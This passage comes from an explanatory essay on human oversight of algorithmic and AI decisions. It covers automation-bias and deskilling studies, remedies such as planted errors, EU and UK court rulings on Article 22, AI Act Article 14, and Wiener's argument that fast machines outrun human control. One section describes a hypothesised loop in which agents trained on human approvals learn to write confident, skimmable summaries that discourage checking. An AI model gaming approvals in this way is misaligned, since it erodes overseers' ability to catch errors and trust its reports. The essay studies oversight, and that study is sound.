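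Other parts of the instruction may do more to give officers real control, because they provide better evidence and more time. Officers must try to check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and may redo the assessment for up to 72 hours before it becomes final. It is unclear whether this has changed their decisions. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, says there are no good answers about how officers use the tool.

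### Biased advice and time pressure

Experimenters can decide in advance which advice will be bad. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated by gender, and the other was programmed to be fair. The European Data Protection Supervisor discusses the experiment in its TechDispatch 2/2025.

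The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their review did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, but participants' own prejudices still affected them. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

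This is stronger evidence than an agreement rate because it compares how people treated good and bad advice. It isn't quite a catch rate, because recommending one man over one woman may be reasonable, and discrimination often shows up only across many decisions. A bank employee who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice it, however carefully she reads. Someone who compares the system's recommendations for hundreds of men and women can find the pattern and have the rule changed.

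Rosbach and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved the experts' accuracy overall. But they also found an automation bias rate of 7%, counting cases in which experts abandoned a correct estimate after receiving wrong advice.

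Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did seem to make them worse, because hurried experts relied more on the wrong advice and moved further from the right answer. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency. Participants were also hurried for only a few minutes in a web-based test, and a reviewer who has worked under a quota for months may behave differently.

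### Does supervising a machine erode the skill it requires?

The Allegheny workers had learned their job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would correct its errors equally well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had raised the same problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades when the operator no longer practices. The operator is also likely to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than average. Watching is a poor substitute for practice because people cannot stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge pointed out that the first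 automated plants had supervisors who had once run them by hand, but that their successors would not have that experience.

Skill seems to help people resist bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

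| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The right-hand column is close to a catch rate, and it is low even for the most experienced group. When the suggestions were right, all three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have noticed that some reviewers were much better than others. The study compared radiologists with different amounts of experience, so it did not show that using AI makes an experienced radiologist worse.

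The best-known evidence for that comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared the share of these unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma in the three months before the centres introduced the AI with the share in the three months after.

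| Period | AI used in the examination | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in unaided examinations fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors may have lost skill, though that would have been a remarkably fast decline. They may also have become less attentive without the highlighting, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

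The study was observational, however, and the patients before and after were different people. The researchers adjusted for some differences between them but could not rule out others. The doctors were also busier, performing 1,382 examinations in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one. Even with AI, the rate was lower than the unaided rate had been before. If the AI was helping, then the doctors had lost more skill than it could make up for, the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time for each patient. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then tested all of them unaided, could distinguish these explanations.

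The study also did not measure whether doctors caught the AI's mistakes. It supports one step of Bainbridge's argument, that people may perform worse on their own after working with a machine. The next step is that they therefore supervise the machine worse. The mammography results make this plausible, but no one has tested it directly.

In a 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents get less practice at the underlying work and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they become worse at judging it. Much of the paper's evidence concerns chatbots and older automation, and some consists of developers' own accounts of their work.

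The paper's most original claim is that poor approvals could make later agents harder to supervise. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on it, so that version learns to write confident summaries that people can skim. The next user then has even less reason to look closely. This happens even if the developer doesn't intend it, as long as training rewards approval and people sometimes approve without checking.

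Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible loop and do not report an experiment showing it from start to finish. But each part is believable, because NELL became less accurate as it trained on its own unchecked beliefs, and people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. Developers could interrupt the loop by checking approvals against a separate measure of whether the work was right before training on them.

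The position paper also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes many actions that the person has to follow and authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. The Allegheny workers supervised a fallible tool for more than a year and still corrected some of its worst mistakes.

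### Remedies that researchers have tested

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before seeing an AI's answer, so that they would be less swayed by it: having them make their own decision first, delaying the answer, and requiring them to press a button to see it. The 199 participants chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. These measures reduced overreliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation without them, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. The measures mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, who may have needed the help least.

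Results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and showed no sign of having become better at telling good advice from bad. They also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. To the researchers' surprise, recording an answer first did not make the work take longer.

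Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's output may therefore do more to maintain their skill than to catch errors. It gives them practice on every case and leaves a record that an auditor can compare with the final decision. It makes little sense when the machine is meant to save them that work, as with LabWizard, because a pathologist who writes her own comment before reading the machine's saves no typing.

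Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the program fail during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its diagnoses than those who had only been told that it could fail. But the training did not remove the risk that someone would follow a false diagnosis.

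Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors during ordinary work too, and giving a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to punish people. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors and look only for those. An organisation has to remove every planted error before the error takes effect, which is easy with a fake command on a screen but riskier with a false entry in a medical record.

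Experiments on accountability give some support for asking reviewers to give reasons. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a simulated flight task in which the automated aid sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Participants who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors in both situations. Being held accountable in this way differs from having to fill in a box for each case, which a busy reviewer can do by pasting in a standard sentence.

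If reviewers have to explain themselves only when they disagree, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Allegheny's rule worked this way, since only a worker who declined a "mandatory" investigation needed a supervisor's approval. Workers still declined about a third of these investigations, but the study cannot show how often they would have declined without the extra step. Requiring a reason for every decision removes the imbalance but takes more time.

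The evidence that limiting workload reduces alert fatigue is mixed. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to computerised reminders and warnings. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Repeating the same reminder for the same patient also reduced acceptance. But the researchers found no effect of workload in itself, and no sign that clinicians paid less attention to a new alert over time. This suggests that removing repeated or useless prompts may help more than shortening the working day. However, lower acceptance does not necessarily mean more mistakes, because clinicians may have been right to ignore some of the reminders.

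Reviewers may also need a better way to divide their attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops collected people's experiences and ideas for better software, so they cannot show which approach catches the most errors.

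Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI, but do not report measurements of how these affect catch rates. All three take up working time. An organisation that limits how many proposals each person reviews has to hire more reviewers, generate fewer proposals or let some through unread.

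## Legal tests of whether human involvement is real

An important EU rule applies only when no human really took part in a decision, so European judges have had to decide whether a reviewer's involvement was real. They usually have only a single case to go on, such as a dismissed driver or a refused loan, and the company's own account of what its staff did. Unlike an experimenter, they cannot plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

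### How a token reviewer could get round the rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Companies may still automate such a decision if they need it for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

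Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan, and an employee clicks "confirm" without reading anything. If the click counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer "solely" automated, so the bank doesn't need an exception and the applicant may lose the right to an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that this right covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises that reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020.

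An employee who adds nothing could therefore leave the applicant worse off than no employee would. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in joint guidelines, which they last revised in 2018. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

The Amsterdam court applied this idea in three linked judgments of 4 April 2023 about drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for fraud, which cost them their income from the app.

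Uber said people had made those decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company told the court that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of its risk team then took the final decision, under protocols that required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. As Uber described it, this process was much better than the one Cigna's former doctors described, because the reviewers had more evidence and either one could prevent the closure by disagreeing.

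In 2021, a lower court accepted Uber's description of its procedure and found meaningful human intervention. The appeal court rejected it for three of the four drivers. The appeal judges wanted evidence that staff had followed the procedure and that their work could affect the result. The GDPR supports that demand because it requires companies to be able to show that they comply with its principles.

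Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as saying that Uber had not made clear "the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases that the Kraków team had decided on the basis of a conversation with the driver after a temporary block. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

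The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court thought this undisputed statement made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

An interview is useful evidence because a driver can explain a strange route that looks like fraud in the data. But Uber could interview every driver and still follow the software every time. A reviewer who studied the trip records carefully without phoning anyone might catch more errors. Uber could have made a stronger case by showing how many of the software's fraud warnings its staff had dismissed, and what a later check found about the warnings they dismissed and upheld. The ruling establishes only that Uber failed to prove its reviewers had done much, not that they missed errors.

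Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", which included meaningful human review. Uber had to tell the drivers which factors had counted in the decisions and how much weight each factor had. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply in two drivers' cases, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU.

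### Decisions that nobody reviewed

The Ola case was mostly about decisions that no human seems to have reviewed. In 2021, a lower court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first Dutch ruling to recognise a right to such an explanation. The appeal court later ordered Ola to disclose how it used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings when it allocated rides.

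The court treated Uber's automatic pricing in the same way. One fare makes little difference to a driver, but the court reasoned that a long series of fares determines what the driver can earn. Uber could not practically have a person approve each fare while the passenger waits. As a remedy, the court required Uber to explain the system, and drivers could use that explanation to challenge the rules behind the fares.

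In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its collective lawsuit, the Dutch foundation WIE International claims that Uber's automatic pay-setting and ride allocation violate Article 22. The foundation's economists made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data earned less per hour as a result. No court has tested these claims yet.

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatic account closures, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal. As Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company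 says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

The two sides disagree about permanent closures, but the temporary blocks are a separate automated decision, whether or not a human reviews the final one. A driver who cannot work for a week loses a week's income even if a careful reviewer later restores the account.

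The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further than Article 22. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. It also protects the people who oversee a platform's automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job.

### SCHUFA and the influence of a score

The Amsterdam judges looked at the work of Uber's reviewers. Eight months later, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a different approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company.

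A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete some entries that she said were wrong. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

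The German court handling OQ's case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender took a "decision", SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The lender would have to explain it if its decision was automated, but could not, because SCHUFA had never told the lender what the logic was. OQ could therefore be left without an explanation she had a right to.

The Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The fact that seems to have mattered most, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, is that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took this description from the German court. The ruling sets no percentage, and whether another lender draws strongly on a score will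 depend on how that lender uses it.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions, and the case went back to the German court to decide whether national law provided one.

### One loan refusal under both tests

Suppose Maria applies for a loan. A credit agency sends the bank a low score, and Jonas, a bank employee, refuses her application. The table shows how the two tests would probably apply to three versions of the story.

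| What happens at the bank | Is the bank's refusal solely automated? (Amsterdam) | Is the agency's score an automated decision? (SCHUFA) |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas refuses every low score without looking further | Yes | Yes |
| Jonas interviews Maria and reads her payslips, but the bank refuses 98% of people with low scores | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Jonas does the same, and the bank lends to half the people with low scores | Probably not | Probably not |

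The tests lead to different results in the second version. Jonas did real work on Maria's case, so the bank has a good argument that Article 22 does not apply to its refusal. But the score determines the outcome of nearly every application, so the agency would still have to comply with Article 22 and explain the score to her. SCHUFA was about a separate company that supplied the score. If the bank had calculated the score itself, the same gap would not arise, and the dispute would probably depend on what Jonas did.

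Neither test measures Jonas's catch rate. A 98% refusal rate, like the Spanish police's 95% agreement with VioGén, could result from good supervision or from none. The SCHUFA test makes sense if the aim is to give Maria rights against whoever largely determined the result, but she can learn little from it about whether Jonas could have recognised a mistake in her score.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

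Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems even if a person always takes the final decision, because it is not limited to "solely" automated decisions. The high-risk list includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many that employers use to manage workers. In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) interprets the article as using human involvement to protect against the harmful effects of algorithmic decisions.

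Paragraph 1 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

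Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If the bank used a high-risk AI system for Maria's application, the list would apply to Jonas roughly as follows:

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Jonas learns that scores are unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country |
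| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The system's instructions warn him not to accept scores automatically |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | He knows what a score of 40 means for the chance of repayment |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can approve Maria's loan despite the score |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | He can halt it if it begins to refuse everybody |

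Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm it separately. Lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The second check will add little if both people compare the same blurry photographs and make the same mistakes.

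Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dividing duties between provider and deployer makes sense because a software company cannot control how a bank organises its staff. But it also means a provider can supply a good override button to a bank that gives Jonas 300 applications a day, which leaves him little time to decide when to use it.

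The bank might then be failing to provide the "necessary support", but the Act sets no maximum caseload and no minimum time per case. It requires providers to declare how accurate their high-risk systems are, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers catch.

Clause 4(b) is particularly weak. Judging by the process-plant experiment, a written warning would probably do less to make Jonas check the scores than seeing the system fail. A bank could plant some wrong scores to see whether he noticed, but the article doesn't require this.

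These duties do not apply yet. Most would have started in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, including credit scoring and managing workers, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

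The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Such standards are voluntary, but once the EU formally adopts one, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. A standard could fill some of the gaps, for instance by requiring providers to test whether typical users notice errors.

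The Dutch data protection authority published the final version of its guidance on Article 22 in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's input. This requirement would help Jonas if he could see Maria's payslips. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot meet it, no matter how long he spends on the review.

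### Britain and California

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. A credit score is a form of profiling, so the test includes some of the reasoning from SCHUFA. The government can specify in regulations which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement and which don't.

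The definition is stricter than the bare word "solely", but it matters less because British companies may now make most significant decisions automatically without one of the old exceptions. The exceptions largely remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender has less reason to hire a token reviewer, because full automation is usually legal. It may still be tempted to, since these safeguards don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

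California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. A person counts as involved only if they:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
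- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people, explain the technology on request and usually offer a way to opt out. A business can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

An earlier draft was broader. It also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, which is close to the SCHUFA test. The regulator dropped this part in 2025 after businesses complained about the cost. Under the final rules, a business can therefore rely heavily on a score without falling under them, as long as somebody properly analyses the score and the other information. (Maria's loan might escape the rules anyway, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal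 financial privacy law covers.)

California's list is the clearest of these definitions, and an employer could use it as a checklist. The second item is the hardest to verify, because a log can show that a reviewer opened a file for 90 seconds but not whether they analysed it. Uber's protocols, as the company described them in Amsterdam, might have satisfied the whole list, so a Californian judge could face the same lack of evidence as the Dutch judges did.

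### Does oversight protect the public or the system?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks such rules can do harm even when organisations follow them. His 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies from around the world. He argues that most people cannot do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. The rules then create a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. When the person doesn't, the agency and its supplier can blame that person instead of answering for their choice of system.

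Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts nevertheless blamed the operators heavily.

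Uber was also involved in a later case, after one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to address the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

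In Europe, the GDPR and the AI Act mainly impose duties and fines on organisations, and the Amsterdam court held the weak review against Uber rather than its staff in Kraków. A token reviewer therefore gives an organisation little legal protection, at least once a case reaches a court that demands evidence. But few cases reach such a court, and an employer can still discipline a reviewer for approving a mistake that nobody could have found in the time available.

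Green's claim about people's abilities also doesn't hold everywhere. Allegheny's call workers and the social workers in the randomised trial both made good use of fallible risk scores. But they had other information and some freedom to use it, so these results fit a narrower version of his argument, that oversight fails where reviewers lack such information and freedom.

Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In their 2023 article *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles, including correcting mistakes, justifying a decision and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. They argue that lawmakers should decide which role they want a human to play and design the rest of the system to make that possible. An Uber driver may reasonably want a chance to answer an accusation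 of fraud before losing their income, even if the conversation rarely changes the result. But a reviewer who silently approves the software's decision doesn't give the driver that chance either.

Green would still allow human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or its representatives would review that evidence before the agency could go ahead. This would supply the measurement that Article 14 leaves out, while the agency can still choose a different system. It would also cost money and delay useful tools along with bad ones. A small town might be unable to run a proper experiment, and results from another town's staff may not apply to its own. The burden would be easier to justify for a tool that helps decide whether to remove children from their families than for one that sorts complaints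 about potholes.

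## Does faster machinery make human control nominal?

Article 14 and similar laws are based on the assumption that an organisation can give its reviewers real control if it tries. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in the journal *Science* in May 1960 that real control becomes impossible once a machine is fast enough. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, published a refutation in the same journal four months later.

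### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but not in time to interfere with it, just as a driver whose brakes work perfectly can hit a wall before he manages to stop. He was replying to the view, common at the time, that a machine's makers could always interfere with it because nothing could come out of it that they hadn't put in.

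The ability to stop a machine is also useless to an operator who can't tell when to stop it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because he can't sense his body's position. He wrote that if a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

This argument requires that the machine can do irreversible harm before anybody understands what is happening, and that its instructions leave out something its owners care about. The machine doesn't need a will of its own. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Even a slow factory could bankrupt its owner this way if he took long enough to learn of the problem.

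Samuel answered that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from rules the programmer specified.

Samuel had a good point about where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener had said something similar. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a 1949 essay in which Wiener predicted that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do". But to conclude that people stay in control, Samuel must also assume that whoever writes the instructions can foresee their results or correct them in time. The pharmacist herself wrongly told her computer that Drug K contained no penicillin. Every missed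 hold followed from that answer, but she had no control over any of them.

Samuel had written IBM's checkers program, which learned from the games it played. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of practice such programs could beat their programmers, and concluded that they escaped their makers' "completely effective control". They did in the sense that Samuel couldn't predict the program's moves well enough to win. But he could stop a game at any time, and losing did no harm. An unpredictable machine is dangerous only when it can do serious damage before somebody stops it.

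Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later fears as "largely unjustified" and objected to blaming computers for human failings. But he endorsed Wiener's remark from the early 1950s that the dangers of machines are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. The bottle factory fits that description well. Wiener did not think disaster was inevitable. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" about what people can leave to machines.

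### When the harm comes before the reaction

Wiener's article describes several ways to lose control of a machine, and they need different remedies. The simplest is to react too slowly. Someone who is watching a system can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

where both sides start from the first visible sign of trouble.

Suppose a bank's software starts sending payments to the wrong accounts. A clerk needs five minutes to notice, three to decide what to do and one to stop the program. If the bank holds every payment for an hour before releasing it, she can cancel them all. If payments leave at once and cannot be recalled, the bank loses 90 payments in those nine minutes at ten a minute, or 9,000 at a thousand a minute. Faster software therefore does more damage when payments leave at once, but the hour's delay lets her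 prevent the damage at either speed.

A machine can be very fast and still leave a person time to intervene. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes how John Glenn insisted on steering his spacecraft by hand when its automatic controls began to malfunction. The capsule was orbiting the Earth at about 28,000 kilometres an hour, but the fault was developing slowly enough to give him time to act.

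The argument is hard to answer where people are too slow, because no training will let a person react within a millisecond. But it applies to fewer systems than it may seem to. Cigna's patients had already had their tests when the doctors signed the denials, and a loan applicant can usually wait a day for an answer. Even the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided in time, though the evidence they relied on was misleading.

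### When there are more cases than minutes

A reviewer who has enough time for any one case may not have enough for all of them. Someone who works 480 minutes a day and needs four minutes a case can review 120 cases a day. If a faster system starts producing 1,200 a day, the reviewer can spend 24 seconds on each, read one in ten properly and approve the rest unread, or keep reading carefully while the queue grows by 1,080 cases a day. After 20 working days, the queue would hold 21,600 cases, or another 180 working days of review.

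Suppose that 2% of proposals are wrong and that a four-minute review catches 75% of the errors in the proposals it covers. The table shows what happens on an average day if no queue is allowed to form. The 30% in the third row is only an example, since nobody knows in advance what share of errors a reviewer will catch in 24 seconds.

| Cases a day and method of review | Wrong | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
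| 120 cases, four minutes each | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,200 cases, a random 120 read for four minutes each | 24 | 1.8 | 22.2 |
| 1,200 cases, 24 seconds each, catching 30% of errors | 24 | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| 1,200 cases, 24 seconds each, catching no errors | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Carefully reading one case in ten catches only 7.5% of all errors, so skimming every case is better if it catches more than that. It probably will if the errors are glaring, such as a bill for a man's pregnancy test. But if the evidence is in a file that takes a minute to open, a 24-second review catches no more errors than no review at all. The reviewer's control is nominal only in the last row, although the workload is the same in the last three rows.

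A manager who counts the errors caught may not notice that anything has changed. In the first two rows, the reviewer catches 1.8 errors a day and is equally careful with each case, but the number of missed errors rises 37-fold.

### When more time doesn't help

A supervisor can also have plenty of time but lack the skill to judge the proposal. Suppose a strong checkers program proposes sacrificing a piece, and an average player has a week to approve or refuse the move. He can try out some of the possible replies, but he probably can't reliably recognise the program's mistakes, since a player who could would hardly need the program.

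However, judging an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but if a machine proposes 83 and 97, anyone can check the answer in a minute. So a supervisor doesn't always have to understand how the machine found its answer. Supervision is harder when no such check exists, as with a treatment plan whose results will take years to appear.

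In *The Supervision Paradox*, which has not been peer reviewed, Naito (2026) argues that generative AI makes this problem worse. An engineer watching a boiler can compare the temperature with a fixed limit, but someone reviewing an AI-written analysis relies on their own sense of what a good analysis looks like. Naito thinks constant exposure to AI output resets this sense, until the machine's style seems normal and small factual errors and gaps in the logic no longer look odd, even to an attentive reader. This differs from losing skill through lack of practice, because the reviewer may be reading all day. Naito cites separate studies for parts of the process but doesn't follow reviewers over time to see whether it happens.

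An organisation could test whether its reviewers have too little time by planting errors in the proposals and giving some reviewers twice as long to check them. If those reviewers catch many more errors than the others, the others needed more time. If they don't, the organisation could give reviewers the full file or bring in someone more experienced. Hiring more people at the same level would not help if they couldn't judge the proposals either.

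### What the 2026 capacity papers prove

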